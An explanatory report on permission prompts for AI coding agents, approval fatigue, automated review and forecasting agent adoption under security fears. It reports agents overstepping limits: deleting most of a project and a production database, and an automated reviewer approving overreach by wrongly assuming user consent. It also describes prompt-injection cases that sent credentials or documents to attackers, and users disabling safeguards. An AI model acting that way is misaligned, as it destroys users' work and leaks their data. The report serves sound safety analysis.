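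Many permission prompts give users too little information to judge the action they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports of agent problems, and 31 of them involved such prompts. A list of the files that a command would change would help a worried person more than another warning.

Fewer prompts should also help, judging by how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped catching dangerous commands. But Yan's rule-writers answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18 and still approved more overreach, so fewer prompts don't guarantee closer checking. Rules that always refuse certain actions are a more dependable way to reduce prompts, because they still hold when the user is tired or in a hurry. In Yan's task, a "never" rule for private information would have stopped the agent from reading bank records and messages without blocking anything the user had asked for,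 but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

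## Do restrictions on agents lead to unsafe workarounds?

People often work around restrictions on agents, especially restrictions that interrupt them many times a day. Most of the evidence suggests they do it for convenience, though the main studies don't measure how frightened people were when they switched a protection off. Limits that interrupt people less can remove much of this motive, but they also shift decisions from users to vendors.

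### Why compliance runs out

Like the security advice that Herley studied, a permission prompt takes effort every time but rarely prevents a loss. Even when it does, the user may never learn what would have happened without it, so a programmer who has used an agent for a month may remember hundreds of interruptions but none that averted a disaster.

The password rules that Adams and Sasse studied similarly created more work than staff at the telecoms company BT could cope with, according to Sasse in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*.

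A decade later, Inglesant and Sasse had 32 employees of a university and a financial company keep a diary of the passwords they used over a working week (*The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, 2010). Most understood why security mattered, and 12 worked in a security team, but they still avoided changing passwords whenever they could. They used 144 different passwords and had to change 40 of them regularly. They changed only ten of the others more than once a year, and five of those only because they had forgotten the old one.

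Beautement and colleagues used the term "compliance budget" for the limit on people's willingness to comply with security rules. The burdens that use it up include mental effort, delays and having to restart a task. According to Sasse, the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and it builds up across security tasks. An agent's permission prompts therefore draw on the same patience as passwords and software updates.

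Suppose a programmer will put up with five minutes of permission prompts a day, which is enough time to read 60 at five seconds each. If the agent asks 200 times, the programmer either approves the other 140 without reading them or turns the prompts off. Those 140 could easily include a request to change the customer database.

In practice, the time employees will spend complying with security rules varies. Interviews with 17 people can show that employees make this trade-off, but not at what point they stop complying. Morales and Casey have begun to use game theory to model how employees who mean no harm decide whether to break rules.

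Some people who run out of patience with a security rule break it, while others avoid situations where it applies. Sasse's examples of workarounds include using a device that jiggles the mouse so that the screen never locks, and emailing copies of restricted documents. But a heavy security burden also led people to stop answering email from home, go without a company laptop, or leave the organisation. Similarly, an employee who is tired of approving an agent's actions may go back to doing the work by hand, which would look the same in usage data as avoiding the agent out of fear.

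### How often people switch the prompts off

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). It also found that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

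The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who never see a prompt. The 25% counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have been fairly safe, because Anthropic provides an isolated environment for running the agent unattended. The company published the figures to argue for replacing prompts with automated review, but they still show that getting round the prompts was common.

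*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some idea of the harm that can follow. It covers 290 public reports about 13 agent products, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Auto-approve was a factor in 80 of the reports. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

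We can't tell from the 80 reports how dangerous auto-approve is. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage. We also don't know how many people used auto-approve without incident. Auto-approve's share of the reports, 28%, is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off. This doesn't show that auto-approve adds little risk, because people may turn prompts off mainly for safer work, and the reports cover many other products.

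Prompt injection was a cause in 21 of the reports, while in 130 the agent simply took a wrong action. People who turn off permission prompts may therefore risk ordinary mistakes more than attacks. But victims are much more likely to notice and report a missing folder than a stolen password, so these figures probably understate the share of attacks.

### Fear or convenience?

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked before each action by default. Users who turned the prompts off were usually rejecting Anthropic's caution, not evading a limit they had set for themselves out of fear. So the figures could have been the same even if none of those users had been afraid.

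When users explain their workarounds, they mostly mention speed and tiredness. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another found it exhausting to read each request. Anthropic says many users wrote broad standing rules for convenience. Wu and colleagues found that 80% of the developers they surveyed used agents to finish tasks faster, so a limit that slows the agent down takes away the most common reason for using it.

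A company can also fear what agents might do while its engineers are impatient with the restrictions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated watching over approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too great a security and legal risk to allow. One of the engineers, Kai Zhou, therefore started building a substitute that used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

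Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, had both motives. He wanted the speed of working with permission prompts off, but without the danger of prompt injection. His fear made him want some other protection rather than more prompts. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about customers who liked its product, so these cases illustrate how the motives can combine but not how common each is.

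Many people seem to resent having to answer so many questions with obvious answers, but those who turn off prompts may not object to being asked about important things. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of practitioners refused to give blanket permission.

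A vendor could tell the motives apart by asking users how worried they are about attacks and then randomly giving some of them fewer prompts. If convenience is the main motive, users who get fewer prompts should turn them off less often, whether or not they are worried about attacks.

### Employers' rules and unapproved AI

Workplace rules show more clearly how fear leads to limits, because managers who fear a leak set rules that others have to follow. In September 2026, the technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals. Over half said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into AI tools their employer hadn't approved (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). This is often called shadow AI.

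In organisations with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% of respondents described shadow AI as widespread, compared with 35% in organisations with a basic policy and a similar share in those with no policy.

This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if strict rules mainly drove people to unapproved tools. However, the survey is poor evidence about the effect of a ban, because it compares strong policies with weak ones rather than employers that ban AI tools with employers that allow them. A comprehensive policy isn't necessarily strict, and may give staff a permitted way to do the job by telling them which tools they can use and what data they can put into them. O'Reilly's Mike Loukides argues that people without such guidance turn to whatever works.

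The pattern is also only a correlation. An employer that writes a comprehensive policy may have more security staff and pay for better approved tools, either of which could reduce shadow AI. Fewer than half of the respondents described their policy as comprehensive, so the 17% is based on about a hundred people at most.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company and found that security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see employees' workarounds. A strictly enforced ban on agents could therefore lead employees to run them on private laptops and leave the security team believing that hardly anyone uses them.

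All 118 employees in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When an official rule took too much time or was impossible to follow, some devised their own protections. The researchers call this shadow security and advise organisations to learn from it rather than suppress it. The participants had volunteered after an appeal in the company newsletter, with encouragement from the head of information security, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did.

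An employee practicing shadow security might remove the names from a few emails before pasting them into an unapproved agent. That is riskier than obeying a ban, but much safer than connecting the agent to the whole inbox. A survey that counts both as "unapproved use" would hide the difference. A company that learned employees were removing names could offer an approved agent that does it automatically.

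Some unapproved AI use isn't a deliberate workaround, because the workers have never heard the rule they are breaking. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports on office workers whose employers had told them nothing about using AI safely.

Fear of prompt injection seems to have little influence on workplace rules. In O'Reilly's survey, 11% of respondents were worried about it, while 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools as a main concern. An employer that bans unapproved tools is therefore more likely to be worried about what staff paste into those tools than about attackers hijacking an agent.

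### Limits that interrupt people less

Nineteen employees in a study by Kirlappos and colleagues said they behaved securely because it took little effort or was part of another task. One described a new part of the office with shared desks, where people couldn't leave papers out overnight because they might sit somewhere else the next day. Employees there didn't need to remember a rule about tidy desks, so they had no rule to work around.

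An isolated environment can do the same for an agent. It is a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release. The company responded with an isolated environment where the agent can change files in its working folder without asking but can't use the network by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

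With 84% fewer prompts, the programmer in the earlier example would see 32 a day instead of 200, and reading them would take less than three minutes. Under the compliance budget, that would leave some patience for the prompts that matter. The programmer would also have much less reason to turn prompts off.

People seem willing to give agents more freedom if they can limit, see or undo what the agents do. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied, 82.2% were more likely to grant an agent permission if it ran in an isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm boundaries, visible actions or a way to undo the agent's actions.

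An isolated environment can also protect people from their own mistakes. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a malicious prompt disguised as an ordinary request for help, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. In 25 repeats, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. Software that looks for instructions contradicting the user could not catch the attack, because the malicious instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only a hard limit on what the agent could read or where it could send data would have stopped it.

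Isolation does little good if the agent has too much access inside the boundary. Wang and colleagues attribute a July 2025 incident, in which Replit's agent deleted a production database, to a configuration that let the agent change production data during a development task. Even a sensible boundary can let data leak. Claude Cowork's isolated environment let the agent contact Anthropic's servers, which the product needed to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

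Overly tight restrictions lead some users back to unsafe workarounds. In 41 of the reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the isolated environment did not suit the work. Some environments blocked legitimate tasks, such as building or testing a program, and the product then offered to run the command outside the environment. After repeated offers, some users disabled the isolation completely. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this by allowing no exceptions, but its isolation also prevented employers' security software from monitoring the agent.

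*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent make changes but holds them back until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user. In 11 other tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But YoloFS can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it still has to ask the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

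### Automated review as the default

Automated review removes most of the remaining prompts. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users in August. On 22 October, the company announced that it would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic promised to notify enterprise administrators before changing their default.

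The most obvious gain is fewer interruptions. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that team and enterprise customers who use automated review complete about 25% more proposed code changes, but these customers chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

Automated review can also be safer than the prompts it replaces. In Anthropic's test, it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Many users had worked around the prompts by writing rules so broad that almost any command could run unchecked, but Claude Code ignores those rules while automated review is on.

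The reviewing model still misses some dangerous actions. In an early evaluation by Anthropic, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

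These misses support part of Wang and colleagues' case for keeping people involved. They argue that a request often leaves out information a reviewer needs, such as which files the user would hate to lose, and that even a perfect model can't recover information it was never given. Their survey of products is less persuasive now. In April 2026, they reported that no product they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and they took this as a sign of automated review's limits. Within four months, a model was making that judgement by default for many Claude Code users.

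Whether people will work around automated review probably depends on how often it blocks harmless actions. In Anthropic's early evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After a block, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task, so the user may not have to do anything. But Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. To do something the reviewer puts in that category, a user has to turn automated review off or run the command personally. If the reviewer wrongly puts many harmless actions in that category, people will have the same reason to turn it off as they had with the prompts.

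The new default, automated review, doesn't automatically reach the people who need it most. Anthropic says the feature is meant mainly for people who skip permission prompts, and admits that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. But users who had already chosen a different default, including those who had turned off all checks, kept their setting unless they accepted an invitation to switch. The change automatically affected people who had left the original setting alone. Those who had been approving requests by reflex are probably safer now, but those who had been reading carefully have a looser limit unless they change it back.

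For all of these people, Anthropic now decides how dangerous an action must be before Claude stops. They start with the same limit however afraid they are, and their fear affects it only if they look for the setting. That could be an improvement, because Anthropic can test attacks that no user could. But Anthropic benefits when people let Claude work for longer, and a customer may bear much of the loss if the reviewer makes a mistake.

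Some users still add their own limits. Zhou uses automated review for all the code he writes, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each response before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health stopped the automated reviewer from approving emails and messages to other people. Kunsman turns it off when he works directly on production systems and checks those actions himself.

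## What this means for forecasting the adoption of agents

A survey of AI adoption would count Zhou, Magnussen and Kunsman as three users of the same agent, without recording the different limits each added. Fear of attacks can change such limits without changing the number of users. A forecast that correctly predicts how many people will have agents can therefore still be wrong about what those agents will be allowed to do.

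### Three forecasts instead of one

It is better to make separate forecasts of the share of people or companies using agents, the autonomy they grant, and the share of consequential actions that are checked by a person or by automated review. A consequential action, such as paying a supplier, is one that could cause a serious or irreversible loss.

Suppose 40 out of 100 companies use agents this year. Each lets its agents take ten consequential actions a day and checks eight of them, so 80 actions a day go unchecked across the 40 companies. Next year 60 companies use agents, and each allows 30 consequential actions a day but checks only half. Adoption has grown by 50%, but 900 actions a day now go unchecked, more than 11 times as many.

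In 2025, worries about agents seem to have restricted autonomy much more than use. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June. Three-quarters said their organisations were piloting or deploying agents or had already deployed them, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. 74% also believed that agents gave attackers a new way in, so at least 49% held that belief while their organisation piloted or deployed agents.

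Distrust of vendors' security is only one of the reasons Gartner gives for the reluctance about full autonomy. The others are doubts about organisations' readiness and distrust of vendors' governance and protection against made-up answers. Fully autonomous agents may also have been too unreliable in mid-2025 to be worth much, regardless of people's fears.

Distrust doesn't seem to limit spending. Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells integration software, surveyed more than 600 technology leaders (Fortune, 2025). Only 6% fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish, and 43% trusted them only with routine tasks. Yet 86% said their companies planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. A forecast based only on budgets would greatly overestimate how much these leaders were ready to delegate.

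Checks on agents can lag behind both their use and their autonomy. The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* reports on a 2025 survey by Asana, which sells work-management software. The survey found that 77% of office workers used agents in some way, but only 19% of organisations monitored how often AI made errors. An organisation that doesn't know how often its agents are wrong will struggle to decide which of their actions to check.

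Some fears make companies more likely to adopt agents. Gartner (2026) reported in November that losing out to competitors because of AI had entered executives' top five emerging risks. A company that fears both attackers and competitors may give agents to all its staff but let the agents do very little unsupervised.

Other companies can also block delegation that users want. *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October 2026, JP Morgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab began stopping unauthorised outside agents from accessing customers' accounts and moving money. Both companies cited regulation and liability, and continued to build their own agent tools. A customer who is willing to let an agent pay the bills may therefore be unable to.

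### A simple model of incidents

News of a breach or a serious failure may lead people to delegate less for a while. Let λ be the number of such incidents a year, and let *a* be the fraction by which each one initially cuts delegation. The cut then fades to *a* × e^(−t/τ) at time t after the incident, where τ is the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its initial size.

Adding up the remaining cut over all the time after an incident gives a × τ. The incident therefore costs as much delegation as a cut that stays at its full size for a time τ and then ends at once. With λ incidents a year,

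average shortfall ≈ λ × a × τ

Suppose there are two incidents a year, each cuts delegation by 20%, and each cut fades with a time constant of two months, or one-sixth of a year. The average shortfall is 2 × 0.2 × 1/6, which is about 7%. Six months after an incident, the remaining cut is 1%.

If each incident instead permanently cuts delegation by 5%, then after three years with two incidents a year, delegation would be at 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the level it would otherwise have reached.

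| Effect of each incident, at two a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 20% cut, two-month time constant | 7% on average |
| 40% cut, two-month time constant | 13% on average |
| 20% cut, six-month time constant | 20% on average |
| 5% permanent cut | 10% after one year |
| 5% permanent cut | 26% after three years |
| 5% permanent cut | 40% after five years |

The permanence of a loss in delegation matters more than its initial size, because a temporary cut mostly disappears before the next incident while permanent cuts accumulate. A 20% fall that fades with a two-month time constant draws much more attention than a permanent 5% fall, but after about eight months the permanent fall has reduced total delegation by more.

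In the week after a security incident, forecasters can't tell a temporary drop in delegation from one that is partly permanent. If delegation falls by 20% and a quarter of that drop is permanent, the first week looks the same as it would if delegation were going to recover fully.

Rapid growth can also hide a permanent loss. If delegation would have tripled in three years without any incidents, six incidents that each permanently cut it by 5% would still leave it 2.2 times as high as at the start. A usage chart would show healthy growth, although delegation would be about ten months behind where it would have been without the incidents.

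The formula is accurate only when the shortfall is small. With a 20% cut and a time constant of two years instead of two months, it gives a shortfall of 80%, which is too high because a new incident can only reduce the delegation that remains. If incidents arrive at random and each cuts what remains by a fraction, the average level of delegation is e^(−λaτ), and the shortfall is 55%.

Each of the three forecasts needs its own values. The breach at the Indian food delivery platform cut digital payments by about 9% for less than three months, and a time constant of roughly one month would fit that drop. Two such breaches a year would lower use by only 1.5% on average. Extra checking may fade even faster, since programmers who had just seen an agent fail seemed to relax after a single correct task.

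### When one incident hits everyone

Many companies rely on the same few models, so an attack that works on one company's agents may work on thousands of others the same week. The formula gives the same average loss for one incident that affects every user as for ten that each affect a tenth of users. The difference matters to forecasters because the average doesn't show how bad the worst year could be.

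Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that cuts delegation by 60%, and that the drop fades with a time constant of two years. Such attacks would add 0.05 × 0.6 × 2, or 6%, to the average shortfall, nearly as much as the two ordinary incidents a year. But any given five years would have a 77% chance of passing without one, so the recent record would probably not include any. If one did happen, delegation over the following year would average about 47% below its expected level. A forecast should describe that year as a separate scenario instead of blending it into an average.

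In the model, incidents are also independent and have the same effect each time. But criminals copy attacks that work, so incidents may come in clusters. Two 20% cuts in the same week would leave delegation 36% lower. A second failure may also put people off more than the first, as it did for the students working with the brick-carrying robot. Or people may get used to bad news and react less each time.

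A large security incident could make a temporary drop in adoption permanent. Employers might ban agents, insurers might stop covering losses that agents cause, and more banks might block outside agents. Those rules could remain in force long after customers stop worrying.

### Online payments and cloud computing

People feared fraud when they began paying by card online, but the practice spread anyway. The share of American adults who had ever bought a product online rose from 22% in June 2000 to 35% in January 2002, 41% in February 2004 and 49% in September 2007, according to *Online Shopping* (Horrigan, 2008). Yet in the 2007 survey, 75% of internet users said they didn't like giving out their card number or personal information online. Since 66% of internet users had bought something online, at least 41% of internet users had done so despite that dislike.

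Some of the growth came from people getting internet access, but the share of internet users who had bought something online also rose, from 46% to 66%. Horrigan estimated that the share would have been 73% if the worried users had felt more confident. Persuading people who found online shopping inconvenient would have added only three points. Fear therefore held back more people than the other attitudes in the survey, but far fewer than the 75% who expressed it.

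Even that estimate is uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Online Shopping*, a press release about the same survey, put the effect of fear at three points instead of seven. The analysis also compares worried and unworried people at one point in time. Some of the unworried may have lost their fear by shopping online. If so, removing fear from everyone else would have had a smaller effect than estimated.

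The number of buyers also only partly reflected how much people relied on online shopping. Quarterly sales rose nearly fivefold, from $7.4 billion to $34.7 billion, while the share of adults who had ever bought online roughly doubled, which suggests that the average buyer was spending about twice as much. Agent use could grow the same way, with existing users delegating more while the number of users grows slowly.

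Horrigan's figures don't show that the fear went away. But buyers were protected from large losses, because US law has limited cardholders' liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50 since long before online shopping. Familiarity probably helped too, since each successful order gave people a reason to place another. The survey didn't test either explanation.

A hijacked agent may be harder to insure against than a stolen card number. A customer can dispute a charge they know nothing about, but if a hijacked agent makes the payment, the bank may argue that the customer authorised it by giving the agent permission to pay. A clear promise to refund such payments would give people who use agents protection closer to what shoppers had as online shopping grew.

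Cloud computing, in which companies rent software, storage or computing power over the internet, followed a similar course in Europe. At the start of 2014, about one in five EU companies with more than ten employees used it, and 39% of them said the risk of a security breach was the main factor stopping them from using it more (Interoperable Europe, *Security risks limits growth of cloud services*, 2014). The share of EU companies paying for cloud services reached 45% by 2023 (Cyprus Mail, 2026) and 53% in 2025 (Eurostat, *Digitalisation in Europe*, 2026).

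Large companies were more worried about breaches than smaller ones, but they were also more likely to use the cloud. In 2014, 57% of large companies cited the risk of a breach, compared with 38% of small and medium-sized ones, while 24% of large companies used public cloud services, compared with 12% of the others, according to Saran (2014). Fear is very unlikely to have caused the higher adoption. Large companies probably had more to lose, more uses for the cloud and more staff to secure it. A forecaster who simply compared worried and unworried companies would wrongly conclude that fear increases adoption.

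The 2014 survey asked cloud users what kept them from using the cloud more, so it mostly measured how much fear limited their use. These figures can't show whether fear fell over the next 11 years or companies got used to it. The figures suggest that adoption can be slow even when it succeeds, since the share of companies using the cloud rose by only about three percentage points a year.

Online shopping and cloud computing are also biased examples. We remember them because they succeeded, and early fears will always look unimportant if we consider only technologies that nearly everyone now uses.

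### When the loss was permanent

Air travel in the United States after 11 September 2001 is a counterexample, although it concerns something people already used. *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (Ito and Lee, 2003) analysed monthly traffic from 1986 to 2003, adjusting for seasons, unemployment and long-term economic growth. It estimated that the attacks caused a temporary fall in demand of more than 30%, and another fall of about 7.4% that had not faded by November 2003. The lasting fall explained over 90% of the gap between demand in November 2003 and its peak before the attacks.

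These two numbers illustrate the incident model. If, for example, the 30% fall had faded with an assumed time constant of three months, airlines would have lost about 0.9 months of normal traffic in total. With a permanent fall of 7.4%, they would lose more than that after just over a year, and the loss would keep growing.

Other research also suggests that some of the loss lasted. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes several studies that found both a temporary and a permanent fall. IATA's *U.S. domestic air travel market 20 years after 9/11* reports that traffic began to rebound within a few months but did not return to its previous trend.

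Fear was only part of the cause of the drop in air travel. New security checks made flying slower, and Ito and Lee think this "hassle factor" especially affected short trips. Between the years ending in June 2001 and June 2003, the number of passengers flying less than 250 miles fell by 26%, while the number flying more than 2,500 miles fell by about 1%. A weak economy contributed to the drop in short trips, but they fell by only 10.5% around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and recession.

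People gave up flying mainly on short trips, where driving was a good alternative. This doesn't prove that hassle mattered more than fear, because a frightened passenger can also drive 200 miles much more easily than 2,500.

After a serious attack, people could stop delegating short tasks to agents but keep delegating long ones. They may go back to booking their own rides, which takes two minutes, but still let agents do a week of programming. New approval steps would add to the effect because they take up a larger share of a short task. If those steps stay after the fear fades, the loss may become permanent.

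A frightening event is more likely to have a temporary effect if the danger clearly ends. The SARS epidemic of 2003 had a dramatic but passing effect on air travel, and containment worked once the outbreak had begun, according to the National Academies' *Incorporating Shock Events into Aviation Demand Forecasting and Airport Planning* (2024). Prompt injection is unlikely to end so clearly, because attackers can keep looking for new weaknesses after a vendor fixes one.

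### How published forecasts have fared

Most published forecasts predict how many agents or users there will be, and they start from widely different figures. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI poised for progress in 2026* cites a May survey in which the consulting firm PwC found that 79% of companies had adopted agents in some capacity. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* says only 17% of organisations had deployed them. An employee trying out an agent might count as adoption in some capacity, but probably not as deployment.

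Even within a single survey series, a temporary fall in deployment can be misread as a retreat from agents, whether out of fear or disappointment. KPMG's figure for agent deployment at large companies rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then fell to 26% in the fourth, according to State of AI's *Enterprise AI Agent Deployment* (2026). KPMG attributed the fall to companies replacing experiments with properly governed systems. By autumn 2026 the figure was 62%, according to *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026).

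In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents built for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. In the announcement, Gartner stated no assumptions about attacks or how customers would react to them, and mainly warned software companies that they could fall behind competitors. Mills was still citing the 40% as a projection in late November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right.

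That forecast could come true without much delegation. If a vendor adds an agent to its accounting software and every customer leaves the agent switched off, the software still counts towards the 40%. The forecast is about what vendors will build, and fear of prompt injection has little effect on that until customers refuse to buy.

In the Gartner survey that produced the 17% figure, more than 60% of organisations expected to deploy agents within two years. The survey seems to date from 2025, since Gartner (2025) was already publishing material from its 2026 technology agenda that October. A straight line from 17% in October 2025 to 60% two years later would pass through about 31% in June 2026. That month, the consulting firm BCG (2026) reported that 30% of respondents said agents were part of their workflows, more than double the share a year earlier. The close match may be luck, because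 the surveys had different respondents and questions, but adoption doesn't seem to be far behind what organisations expected.

Forecasts of autonomy look less reliable. Kaohoon International's *Gartner Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability* reports that 27% of chief executives and other senior leaders expected their organisations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. But Gartner says on its page about agents that fully autonomous ones aren't ready for most business uses. IT and security staff will have to decide which permissions to grant, even if chief executives know their own plans best.

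Some forecasts of agent autonomy are hard to test because their wording is vague. Gartner (2025) predicted that agents would intermediate 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. "Intermediate" could cover both comparing suppliers and paying them, though a hijacked agent could do far more damage if it can make payments.

Gartner does consider security in other forecasts. It expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, for reasons that OODA Loop lists as rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. Blake reports that 93% of the large companies in KPMG's survey were over budget, so cost could stop many projects before security fears do. TMTPost's *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势* reports Gartner's forecast that by 2028, a quarter of company security breaches will trace back to the abuse of agents.

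Meanwhile, Gartner expects the average Fortune 500 company to have 150,000 agents by 2028, up from about 15 in 2025 (*Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI*, 2026). If both forecasts are right, breaches and agents will increase together. That implies either that each breach reduces delegation only briefly or that the benefits of agents grow faster than security fears.

Asana's survey comes closer to measuring delegation itself. The 2,025 office workers it surveyed in the United States and Britain gave a figure of 27% of their work for 2025 and expected it to reach 43% within three years. Reports differ on what the 27% means. The AI Economy describes it as work that people already gave to agents, and the trade publication HR Dive as work they would delegate. *Why workers still hesitate to embrace their AI colleagues* (Carey, 2025) describes it as the share of employees who felt ready to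 delegate.

If workers already delegated 27%, reaching 43% in three years requires growth of about 17% a year. If 27% was only what they were willing to delegate, actual delegation could have been far lower, and reaching 43% would require much faster growth. British workers expected to delegate slightly less, 32% within a year and 41% within three, according to Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'*.

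The workers complained mainly about competence. In the same survey, 62% called agents unreliable, and 54% said agents created extra work. The most common uses were taking meeting notes, organising documents and scheduling meetings. Mark Hoffman, who leads Asana's research, told The AI Economy that people happily hand over administrative chores but not work that represents them. The share of delegated work could therefore rise a lot without anyone giving an agent access to money or letting it write to customers.

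The incident model gives an idea of how much security could affect Asana's forecast. If workers would otherwise reach 43%, two temporary shocks a year of the size used earlier would lower that to about 40%. Six permanent losses of 5% would instead lower it to about 32%, eliminating more than two-thirds of the expected growth. But workers may already have allowed for some bad news when they answered, and better agents could easily outweigh either effect. The three-year forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to tell whether the workers were right.

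### What to measure

Forecasters need measurements that would come out differently depending on how fear works.

| Indicator | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people whose agent acted for them in the past month, by type of task | It rises for email and research but not for payments | Fear or distrust limits particular actions more than use |
| Auto-approve among users followed from their first session, excluding changes of default | It rises only for actions that people can reverse | The calibration view |
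| Share of irreversible actions checked, and share of harmless test attacks caught | Checks stay frequent, but catches fall | Approval fatigue, as in the workaround view |
| Permissions one month and six months after a widely reported attack | Low-risk permissions are still missing after six months | Over-caution, and the permanent version of the incident model |
| The same permissions | They are back to normal within a month or two | The mostly-talk view, if the danger hasn't changed |
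| Unapproved agents on company networks after a ban | The number hardly falls | The workaround view |
| Purchases by agents before and after a refund guarantee | They rise sharply | Fear of bearing the loss was holding people back |
| Banks and shops that block outside agents | The number grows | Low use no longer says much about users' own fears |

To help forecasters, vendors would have to regularly publish their data on permissions and auto-approve, use the same definitions each time, and say when a new default explains a change. The figures would also have to include people who stopped using the agent.

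A company could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a harmless but suspicious request to those an agent normally sends for approval, and recording whether they refuse it. The share of test requests refused is a better measure of oversight than the number of approvals, because someone who approves everything still leaves a record of human review for every request.

The six-month comparison of permissions would improve forecasts most, because it distinguishes a temporary drop in delegation from a permanent one. It requires a large sample, though. Suppose 40% of users normally let an agent send email without asking, and news of an attack permanently reduces that share to 38%. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 9,000 users affected by the news and as many similar users who weren't. Most academic studies of agents so far have had a few hundred participants or fewer, but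 a large vendor could run the comparison on a small fraction of its customers.
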